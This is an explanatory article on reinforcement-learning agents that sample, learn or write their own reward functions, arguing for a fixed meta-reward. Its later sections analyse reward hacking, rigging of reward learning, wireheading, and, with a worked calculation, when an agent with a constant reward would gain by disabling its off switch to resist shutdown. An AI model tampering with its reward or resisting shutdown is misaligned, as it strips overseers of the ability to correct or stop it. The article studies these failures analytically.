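# Agents that set their own rewards, and the case for a fixed meta-reward

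## Reward functions and who sets them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to get as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. A human designer usually writes the rule that determines the reward. Some agents instead sample, learn or write such rules themselves, and an agent free to choose any rule can pick one it already satisfies and then have no reason to do anything useful. One proposed remedy is a fixed meta-reward, a standard for ranking the rules an agent might adopt, which the agent cannot change.

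### The basic terms

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird in a three-by-three grid where walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two.

The *state* describes the agent's situation: where the bird is, whether it is hungry, and where the worm is. The *actions* are moving in any of four directions and eating. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function π that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. For the bird, it assigns 1 to eating a worm and 0 to everything else.

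An agent that cared only about the next number would never walk down an empty corridor, so the usual objective is a sum over the future, the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones. At γ = 0.99, the value Sorg and colleagues used, a reward of 1 for a worm on the eighth step adds 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, to the return, and the same reward on the hundred-and-first step adds about 0.37. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for this γ.

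The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \text{actions chosen by } \pi\,\right]$$

Learning uses reward to correct estimates of this kind. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s, and after each step that takes it from s to a new state s′ it makes the adjustment

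$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\right]$$

where α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and every estimate starts at zero. The first worm lifts the estimate for eating on that square to 0.1. The next time the bird steps onto the square with a worm in the same place, the estimate for that step rises to about 0.01, and over many visits the credit spreads back along the corridor. The policy then favours the actions with the highest estimates.

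This formula takes the reward r as given, and the update doesn't check it against worms or against what the designer wanted. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues make the more general point that the algorithm tries to maximize whatever reward it receives, regardless of where the reward comes from or what it means.

### Three pairs of terms

An exogenous reward, such as one point per worm, is defined without reference to the agent's own features and usually comes from a designer or the environment. An endogenous reward is one that the agent chooses, learns or computes from its own states or outputs. A curiosity bonus for each observation the agent failed to predict is endogenous by this definition, because its size depends on what the agent has learned so far.

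Usage varies, though. *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) counts such bonuses as exogenous mechanisms because a designer put the drive there. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grants that curiosity methods reduce reliance on outside standards, but holds that full autonomy, with norms arising from the agent's own organisation, remains unrealised. Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates who wrote a rule from what the rule takes as input, since a designer can write a rule that reads the agent's internal state. For an agent that might trivialise its own goals, whether it can replace the rule matters more than either distinction.

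*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "exogenous" in a technical sense unrelated to who sets the reward. The exogenous part of a reward is the part that the agent's actions do not affect, such as the share of a mobile network's performance that depends on how many customers are nearby.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, distinguish extrinsic rewards, which define the task and capture the designer's preferences, from intrinsic rewards, which are signals that help the agent learn. Many systems use both. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common approach is to add the two in a weighted sum, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

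"Intrinsic" and "endogenous" mean different things. A designer who wants a robot to find food in boxes might give it a small reward for opening any box, full or empty. That reward is intrinsic because opening boxes isn't the task, and exogenous because it is defined only in terms of boxes. Singh and colleagues observe that all of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, arise within the animal, so "intrinsic" can't simply mean "inside". They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ by degree, depending on how directly the rewarded thing contributes to success. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) likewise places human motives on a spectrum. An amateur painter who paints for its own sake but also wants a beautiful picture falls somewhere in the middle.

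The last pair, reward and value, is simple to define but easy to confuse. Reward is what the agent gets now, and value is its forecast of the reward it will get. The square beside the worm gives no reward but has a high value.

Animals show the same division. Evolution has hard-wired animals to find primary rewards, such as food, water and sex, rewarding. Secondary rewards, such as money and points in a game, become rewarding because an animal or person has repeatedly encountered them together with primary ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the reward function corresponds to primary reward, and that the learned value function underlies secondary reward.

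Singh and colleagues class intrinsic rewards, such as the pleasure of exploring, as primary. The psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory would make that pleasure a secondary reward, because it traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, or to stimuli that learning had tied to those needs. The evidence contradicted his theory. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and they crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. And a secondary reward loses its effect unless it is still paired with a primary one, but the chance to explore keeps its effect without that pairing. A curiosity bonus therefore belongs in the reward function, and an agent learns value estimates from it, as it does from food.

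Learning can correct a mistaken value estimate, but not a mistaken reward function. If the worms stop coming to a corridor, the agent's estimate for that corridor falls. But an agent that receives a point for spinning in circles will accurately learn that spinning has high value.

### Why an agent might set its own rewards

Rewarding an agent only for what the designer wants often fails in practice, even when the designer knows exactly what that is.

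One reason is that the real goal may produce rewards too rarely. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, considers a simulated animal that receives a large reward for each surviving offspring. To get the first reward, it has to feed, avoid harm and find a mate, perhaps many times over, without any reward along the way. Random behaviour is unlikely to complete this sequence, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

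Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid with two boxes and let it live for 20,000 steps, with no food in the boxes for the first 10,000. After that, every closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. A reward based only on eating gave the agent no feedback about boxes during the first half of its life. The experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions and kept the one whose agents ate most. It penalized a hungry agent 0.05 per step, but only 0.01 on steps when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and learning the route between them, so they were ready when the food came. They ate more than agents with the best reward based only on eating.

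Another reason is that the agent may plan too few steps ahead. In the bird's world, the bird never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead. If it plans only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, it finds no reward on any path it considers, so every action looks equally good and it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues gave such birds an extra reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. An action repeated immediately earns nothing, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. This bonus sends the bird systematically through the corridors until the worm is within its planning depth. For each planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the mixture of this bonus and the worm reward that yielded the most worms. The mixture made no difference at depth zero, where the bird ignores every reward, or at depths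 of eight and above, where it could already plan a path to any worm. At the depths in between it helped a good deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

A limit on what the agent perceives can hurt performance more than a limit on planning. Singh and colleagues ran a version in which the bird plans to unlimited depth but cannot see the worm until it stands on the same square. Its learned model then predicts food wherever it has found food before. Rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best mixture of rewards, which put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions and 0.147 on eating, the bird ate 408.7. The agent rewarded only for the designer's goal therefore did far worse by that goal than one rewarded mostly for something else.

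These are toy worlds, and the authors picked the bonus because they expected it to help, but the reasoning is fairly general. However, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate reward, and that the potential gain shrinks as agents improve.

A larger gap in the argument is that in every one of these experiments, people searched for the reward function and gave it to the agent. A designer who can simulate thousands of lifetimes in advance has no need to let the agent choose its own reward. The results show only that the reward an agent pursues should sometimes differ from the goal it serves.

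The case for letting the agent choose its own rewards rests mainly on open environments, where no one can run the search beforehand. Designers make mistakes even in closed environments. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) describes an agent that has to reach the next room but keeps trying to pass through the wall because a flawed reward function rewards the attempt. In an open world, the designer also has to foresee foods, dangers and rivals that do not yet exist. Bailey points out that an agent with a fixed reward function can adapt only by finding new means to the same end. His simulated creatures instead inherit the weights in their reward function from their mothers, with revisions based on the mothers' own experience. Without any intervention, they gave up a behaviour that the original reward had favoured but that harmed the population.

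### Two levels

All these arrangements share a structure. At the lower level an agent learns to pursue a reward function. At the upper level some process picks the reward function. Singh and colleagues write the upper level as a search:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\,F(h)\,\right]$$

R is the set of available reward functions, h is the whole history of an agent that learns from r throughout its life, and F is the score that the upper level gives to that history. For the bird, F counts worms. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem. Because R includes the reward that translates F most directly, r* does at least as well as that reward on average, though a search may fail to find r* in practice.

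Exhaustive search soon takes too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a gradient method that has two levels. The lower level adjusts the policy to earn more intrinsic reward. The upper level calculates how a small change to the intrinsic reward function would have altered the policy, and therefore the extrinsic reward earned over a lifetime, then changes the function to increase that total. The extrinsic reward affects the policy only by shaping the intrinsic reward.

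Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose the same structure for AI agents that serve people. For example, when a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network turns heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward for the agent to pursue. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. They describe this as optimising user feedback at the top level and measurable signals from the environment at the low level, and they expect a small amount of human feedback to support a large amount of learning without supervision.

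In each of these schemes, the top-level score comes from outside the agent: a count of worms, the reward for a task, a satisfied user. Bailey tries to replace the explicit score with survival, but the world outside the agent still determines what survives. The difficulty begins when the agent must also choose its own reward function. A reinforcement learner makes choices by comparing values, which it can compute only once it has a reward function. Molinaro and Collins describe the same circularity in people, who select goals by their value while their goals shape what they find valuable, and suggest that it may help explain habits and addiction. Success at the lower level can't settle the choice, because each candidate reward defines success differently, so the agent needs some other standard for choosing among reward functions.

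## How an agent can sample, learn or write its own rewards

Working systems avoid this circularity by keeping something fixed while the reward function changes. Gradient methods and inheritance adjust a reward function without the agent choosing anything. An agent plays a larger part when it samples its reward from a set of goals, learns it from someone else's feedback, or gets it from a language model that writes tasks and scores.

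*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* separates two questions about autonomy: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success come from the agent or from outside. An image classifier that learns from human labels has neither kind of autonomy, because the labels both set the criteria and determine whether each answer is correct. The systems below all evaluate their own behaviour to some degree, but they differ in how far their criteria come from people.

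### Sampling a goal

A standard reinforcement learner receives rewards but has no access to the rule that produces them. An agent that sets its own goals needs the rule too, because it has to work out for itself whether it has succeeded. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly define a goal as a pair:

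$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. In a maze, the description might be a pair of coordinates, and the function might give 1 when the agent stands on that square and 0 otherwise. The description can also be an image of the desired scene or a sentence such as "find a red object". The policy takes this description as an input alongside the state, so a single agent can learn to reach many goals.

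Engineers usually define an agent's goals and assign them. Colas and colleagues call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and learning signals. Moving the goal generator inside the agent is often enough to make an ordinary system autotelic, so the difference can be small in practice. A curiosity bonus doesn't make an agent autotelic, because the bonus follows the same rule throughout and the agent never represents a goal.

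*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an agent that draws a goal from a sampling distribution at the start of each training episode. The agent then follows its policy for that goal, scores itself with the matching reward function and learns from the score. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) describe the result as a curriculum that the agent makes for itself, in which it moves from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered every skill it can learn.

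An agent that chooses its own goals needs a rule for deciding what to practise next. One common rule is learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions or skills improve. The agent makes no progress on goals it always reaches or never reaches, so the sampler favours the goals in between. The agent's record determines which goals those are, but the designer chose learning progress as the criterion.

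The goal space also limits the agent. An agent that can describe goals only by coordinates can't set itself the goal of making a tool. Recent systems use large language models to widen the space. According to *HERAKLES* (2025), some generate new goals along with the rewards for reaching them, while others prioritize goals from a ready-made list.

In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a language model writes the reward functions as short Python programs. In a survival game, one program checks whether the agent has a stone pickaxe and rewards the agent if it does. The program also lists what the agent needs beforehand, such as wood, stone and a nearby crafting table, and names an earlier program to run for anything missing. During training, the system samples a target program, follows its list back to a step the agent can attempt immediately, and rewards each step as the agent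 completes it. The agent trains only on these rewards.

Several rules limit easy rewards. The sampler skips any program whose success condition already holds. Otherwise, an agent with a stone pickaxe would complete the pickaxe program without moving. Rewards also shrink as the agent masters a skill. The reward is about 2 for a skill at which it succeeds half the time, and 10, the maximum, for one at which it succeeds 5% of the time. A new program enters the archive only if a language model judges it correct, feasible and different from the existing ones, and a copy of the agent then raises its success rate on the program by at least five percentage points in trial training. A program that any behaviour satisfies would fail this last test, because its success rate would start at 100% and could not rise.

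Bornemann and colleagues tested the agents on achievements that people had defined. In the game Craftax-Classic, the agents' median performance was six times that of earlier methods that also set their own goals, and only these agents mined diamonds reliably. In a simulated household, where the language model saw the starting state but no source code, median success was 66.7%, against 0% for the earlier methods. Because the achievements came from outside the system, these results are good evidence that the programs captured skills people recognise as useful. However, the agent in training did not help write the programs, and neither it nor the language model could change the tests for admitting them.

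*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) gives the agent more control, though still under a set formula. Its language model proposes play tasks for a robot based on the scene, the robot's existing skills and its past failures. The system favors tasks that are new but not too difficult. Each pairing of an object with a skill gets a novelty score of 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier attempts, and a task's novelty score is the average over its pairings. An untried pairing scores 1, one with three attempts scores 0.5, and one with 99 scores 0.1. Repeating an easy task therefore lowers its novelty score each time, whether or not the robot succeeds.

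### Learning a reward from a caregiver

People also acquire goals from each other. A child learns from praise and correction, and usually keeps behaving as taught after the adult leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tried to reproduce this in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Their agent can turn or step forward, and each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, but only for the first 6,000 episodes.

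An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the square. With the caregiver gone, the only reward left was the penalty for moving, so the agent correctly learned never to step forward.

A second agent stored the caregiver's rewards while they lasted and trained a neural network to predict the reward for a given action in a given state. Once the caregiver had left, the prediction took the place of the missing reward:

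$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

$R_e$ is the cost of moving, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward, and $R_i$ is the reward the network predicts. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this substitute, the agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

In new places, an agent that keeps learning from a learned reward has an advantage over one that keeps its old policy and stops learning. Predicting the reward for one action is easier than planning a whole sequence, so the reward model may still be right where the policy fails. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested this by training agents on grids with one obstacle and then moving them to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from the learned reward did better than agents with frozen policies, and did not differ significantly from agents that received the caregiver's true rewards.

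They also argue that internalizing helps an agent that can't plan far enough ahead, like Sorg and colleagues' bird, because the agent can adopt goals that earlier learners found useful.

The method failed when the reward model had too little training. With a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while the number of times it reached the square fell. It had found a loop of moves that the network scored highly but that never reached the square. This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well by its reward signal but badly by the goal the signal was meant to represent. An observer of the grid could see the mistake at once, but the agent couldn't, because the faulty model was its only measure of success.

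More feedback reduces this risk. Each doubling of the number of caregiver rewards cut the model's test error about tenfold. In principle, the caregiver should stop when more feedback is no longer worth giving, but the learner can only weakly estimate its value in advance. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cultural evolution could estimate this value on average, which again puts the judgement outside the agent.

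A harder problem is that an agent can confuse means with ends. In another experiment, a second player could reach a goal only after the agent moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when the player reached it. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. But a real caregiver might well praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn that the agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal. They did not test this version. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because a model that predicted the praise perfectly would still reward the agent for moving boulders when nobody needed to pass.

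### Having a language model write tasks and scores

Language models can propose tasks and judge attempts at them when no caregiver is present to give feedback and no program can check the result. Some systems derive the reward from a model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. Others use a separate model to score the attempts.

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent of the latter sort. It plays video games from the screen image with a simulated keyboard and mouse. At its core is a small model from Google's Gemini family, which the team first trained largely on recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. To let it improve in unfamiliar games without more human play, they built a loop:

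1. A Gemini model called the task setter looks at the state of the game and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there.
2. The agent attempts the task, which produces a video.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, uses a written rubric to rate the video from 0 to 100. The rating depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
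4. The agent trains on its scored attempts. The task setter receives the evaluation results and can then concentrate on weak skills.

Human input comes through the rubric, whose wording the team adjusted until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small sample.

The researchers tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. To isolate the effect of the scoring, they first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But these scores came from the same reward model that had guided the training, so part of the gain could reflect behaviour that the model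 scores too highly.

A test of the full loop gives stronger evidence. After training on tasks from the task setter, the agent followed instructions from a person through the game's early stages. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine whether a shelter stands, so that result doesn't depend on how the reward model scores the video.

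The team also trained the agent in photorealistic city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes that it had not trained on.

Whether this agent sets its own reward depends on what counts as the agent. The model in training receives tasks and scores from two other models and can't alter either of them. The three models together set their own tasks and mark their own work, but mostly by criteria that people supplied. The team told the task setter to concentrate on skills that advance the game, such as gathering resources and building. If the team had asked only for achievable tasks, the task setter could have proposed standing still.

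### Testing a reward before using it

A reward model that judges a whole piece of work can miss a specific error. Suppose a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A check that the file exists will pass the report, and a language model that judges its general quality may pass it too. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that drafts a separate reward for each office task and checks the draft for errors before using it.

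Three language models first list what a good answer must achieve, using only the task. They revise their lists after seeing a few initial attempts, and another model merges the lists. Each requirement becomes either a pass/fail test or a rubric graded fail, partial or full, and the system attaches a repeatable check to it. For the weekly report, the check recalculates the rate from the source rows and returns a verdict with the expected rate (78%) and the rate it found (92%).

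To test its draft reward, the system then generates control cases that should pass, error cases designed to break one requirement, and boundary cases that nearly meet it. Language models label the cases without seeing the draft reward or the purpose of each case. When the draft's result differs from a label, the system can propose a repair.

Let $G$ be the cases on which the current reward agrees with the labels, and $F$ the new cases on which it disagrees. Let $\widetilde{G}$ be the cases on which the repaired reward agrees, and $\widetilde{U}$ those on which it reaches no verdict. The system accepts a repair only if

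$$G \subseteq \widetilde{G}, \qquad F \cap \widetilde{G} \neq \varnothing, \qquad \widetilde{U} = \varnothing$$

The repair must preserve every earlier agreement, correct at least one new failure and leave no case undecided. Suppose a draft gets nine of twelve cases right. A repair that corrects the other three but breaks one of the nine would raise the total to eleven, but the rule would still reject it.

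When the attacks find no more failures, or the budget runs out, the system freezes the reward and starts using it. In each round, the agent produces three answers: one from the task alone, one that it can revise up to twice in response to failed checks, and one that follows suggestions from a separate module. A panel of language models ranks them. Another answer replaces the first only if it ranks higher and passes every test that the first one passes. The reward can change again only between rounds. If it changed during a round, a better score might only reflect an easier standard.

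The reward guides revision and selection, but the model's weights never change. Feng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with the reward to future work. They evaluated the final answers with benchmark graders whose scores the system never saw. On 50 office tasks, the share that succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0%. On 104 task versions from a second benchmark, Claw-Eval, it rose from 78.4% to 83.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain includes zero. Average scores rose by 1.16 points out of 100 on the office tasks and 2.03 on Claw-Eval, and only the Claw-Eval gain was clearly above zero.

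Revision seems to account for much of the improvement in consistency, since always delivering the revised answer gave even higher shares, 56.0% and 87.5%, though lower average scores than selection. The system also makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and no comparison used equal compute, so more attempts with an ordinary selection method might have done as well.

When the benchmark grader preferred one answer to another, the constructed reward did not reverse the order in 82.3% of pairs on the office tasks and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. These figures may be too high, since the system may have seen some of the answers while building the reward.

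The labels used in the testing are a weak point because they come from language models whose accuracy Feng and colleagues did not measure. The repair rule protects wrong labels as firmly as right ones, and a requirement is not checked if none of the three drafting models included it. Freezing the reward keeps the standard from drifting during use, but an agent can still exploit its errors.

### The parts that stay fixed

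*Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that in curiosity methods and agents that practise their own goals, an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress. This is also true of the newer systems, but the engineered part is different. It includes the list in a system that samples goals from one, while in a system that writes its own rewards it may be only the test that a new reward has to pass. In the table, "agent" means the part of the system that acts.

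| Route | What changes | What changes it | What the agent cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a goal space | The goal for each episode, and the reward with it | A sampling distribution, which may follow learning progress | The rule for ranking goals, and often the goal space |
| Sampling from reward programs (CODE-SHARP) | The archive of programs | Proposals from a language model and results from trial training | The admission test, the exclusion of satisfied goals and the scaling of rewards |
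| Choosing play tasks for a robot | The task to practise | Proposals from a language model and the record of past attempts | The formula for novelty and the preference for manageable tasks |
| Learning from a caregiver | The model of the caregiver's reward | The caregiver's feedback | The feedback, and the reward model once the caregiver has left |
| Training on written tasks and scores (SIMA 2) | The tasks, and the scored attempts the agent learns from | The task setter, in response to evaluation results | The reward model, its rubric and the threshold for success |
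| Drafting and testing a reward (Reward Engine) | The requirements and their checks | Disagreements with labelled cases, and lessons between rounds | The user's task, the rule for accepting repairs and, during a round, the whole reward |

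## Why a free choice of reward ends in trivial goals

CODE-SHARP skips any goal the agent has already reached, and Reward Engine freezes its reward during use. Without restrictions of this kind, an agent that picks whichever reward function promises it the most reward will pick one that demands nothing of it. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses its reward function from a class of candidates.
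2. The class contains a reward function that is very easy to satisfy.
3. The agent ranks the candidates by how much reward it expects to collect under each.
4. Nothing else affects the ranking.

If all four hold, the agent adopts the easy reward function and has no reason to do the work a harder one would have required. But an agent might not rank rewards this way, since it could instead judge the candidates by its current goals.

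### Deriving the result

Suppose that no candidate gives more than 1 per step. The most an agent can collect is then 1 at every step forever, which puts a ceiling on every value:

$$V^{\pi}_{r}(s) \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same bound for agents that can rewrite their own goals. If the class of candidate rewards contains the constant reward, which gives 1 in every state, no other candidate can beat it, because its value equals the bound, 1/(1 − γ), under every policy.

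Once the agent has adopted the constant reward, each action gives 1 now and leads to a state worth 1/(1 − γ), so every action has the same value:

$$Q(s,a) = 1 + \gamma\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

A Q-learning agent that starts with all its estimates at zero will raise them towards this ceiling, where the corrections stop. It never learns that one action is better than another, because none is. For a while it may seem to prefer an action, but only because it tried that action first. With α at 0.1, the first action it tries in a state raises that action's estimate to 0.1 while the others stay at zero, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will keep repeating it.

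If an agent can set its own reward without limit, no choice is best, because a constant reward of 2 beats a constant reward of 1, and 3 beats 2. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks what would keep such an agent out of "perpetual bliss", in which every state is infinitely rewarding.

Removing constant functions from the class would not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that for any policy, there is a rule that gives the full score of 1 whenever the latest action is the one that policy prescribes. This rule isn't constant, because other actions score less. But an agent that adopts the rule for its current policy will get the full score at every step without changing its behavior.

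Researchers have to guard against the same outcome when they let a system learn its own loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Gershman notes that such a function could become vacuous by giving every output the maximum reward, and that researchers typically prevent this by tying it to an objective measure of task performance. Zheng and colleagues' gradient method uses the extrinsic reward as that measure.

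### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in cell 0, at the end of a corridor, and a parcel lies in cell 10. The robot may choose any cell as its goal. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that it begins in the goal cell and nothing for other steps, and γ is 0.9. If the goal is d cells away, the robot earns nothing for the first d steps and 1 per step after that, for as long as it stays. The goal is therefore worth

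$$V(d) = \gamma^{d} + \gamma^{d+1} + \dots = \frac{0.9^{d}}{1-0.9}$$

| Distance to the goal | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the robot's own cell) | 10 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5.90 |
| 10 (the parcel) | 3.49 |

The robot chooses cell 0 and stays there. Its designer wanted it to go to the parcel, but that wish is not part of the comparison.

A bonus for choosing the parcel would change the robot's choice only if it exceeded 6.51, the gap between the two values. Tripling the reward at the parcel would also work, because three times 3.49 is about 10.5, which is more than the 10 for standing still. But tripling it fails if the robot can also choose a reward of 3 for standing still.

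How much the robot can trivialise its task depends on which reward rules the class contains. It can choose the constant reward only if the class includes rules that ignore where the robot is. A robot restricted to rules of the form "be in cell g" can still choose a goal it has already met, as long as the class includes its present cell. Both choices are worth 10 in an undisturbed corridor. If passers-by sometimes knock the robot out of its cell, the goal already met is worth a little less, while the constant reward is still worth 10. With cell 0 as its goal, the robot prefers staying to moving and will learn to come back after a knock, whereas it has no preference under the constant reward.

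Even when the class contains no reward the robot already satisfies, the robot can still make a trivial choice by picking the nearest goal. Gershman likewise concludes that an agent choosing among goal states to maximize value would repeatedly select the nearest achievable one. Suppose the designer bars the robot from choosing the cell it is in. Cell 1 then has the highest expected reward, 9. When the robot arrives there and has to choose again, cells 0 and 2 tie at 9, and it may shuttle between cells 0 and 1 forever. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it will take 100 steps on average to reach the parcel, instead of 10, and will then leave because it cannot choose the cell it is in.

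This choice depends on discounting. At γ = 0.999, cell 1 is still worth more than the parcel, but only slightly (999 against 990). An agent that maximized only its average reward over an endless run would be indifferent among all the cells it could reach and stay in.

### Steering a reward that someone else sets

An agent that can't choose its reward outright may still end up with an easy one if it can influence how it learns its reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does better by asking the mother, and so chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If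 both parents would give the same answer, the choice of parent makes no difference, and the child learns something about the world.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy affects which reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. In such a process, the agent may even accept a policy that is certain to lower its score on every reward function under consideration, if that policy makes it more likely to end up with one that is easier to score well on.

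Preventing rigging isn't enough. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black in a game of chess, and the agent is meant to get the reward function for its colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process counts as unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its own side fails to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

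The stronger condition is that the learning process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, the simulated caregiver rewarded the green square whatever the agent did, so the agent could not influence the reward function. The process would not meet this condition if the caregiver were a human whom the agent could persuade to reward something else.

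### Whether the agent would idle or defend its reward

An agent with a constant reward has no reason to work, though its designers' power to switch it off may give it a reason to act. Otherwise, it would seem to have no reason to do harm, and would idle until its designers switched it off and tried a different design.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its moves are legal and who has won. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its reward rule with one that always returns 1. Its reward then no longer depends on chess, and it only has to make sure nobody restores the old rule. They also describe a more general worry that a highly intelligent agent would adopt a trivial goal and then try only to survive.

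Whether the agent would resist someone restoring the old rule depends on how it scores the future after that change. If it uses its current rule, every step still scores 1, and it has no reason to prevent the change. If it counts the reward it will actually receive, the change is a loss, so it has a reason to resist.

Take an agent that counts actual reward, and suppose that at each step there is a probability p that someone switches it off for good. The constant reward is then worth

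$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, this comes to about 50, half of what the agent would expect if it were safe. With γ at 0.9, the same risk lowers the value from 10 to 9.17, a loss of about 8%, and with γ at 0.5 the loss is about 1%. An agent that looks further ahead therefore gains more from removing the risk.

A robot whose goal is to stand in a particular cell loses reward if it leaves to defend itself, because it earns nothing while it is away. Suppose it could end the 1% risk by leaving its cell, disabling the off switch and returning. At γ = 0.9, even a one-step trip would lose more reward than it gained. At γ = 0.99, a trip of up to 34 steps would be worth making. An agent with a constant reward seemed likely to idle because it earns 1 whatever it does, but for the same reason it loses nothing by defending itself, so even the slightest risk is reason enough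 to resist.

This applies only to an agent that can foresee the shutdown. A simple Q-learner can't learn from an event that happens once and ends its learning, so it would probably idle.

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward. The agent it describes receives rewards from people, rather than writing its own reward function, and has to work out what those rewards depend on. If people send a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, the agent may suppose that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

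In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read. To find out which one determines the reward, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera reads. This is *wireheading*, obtaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing the task.

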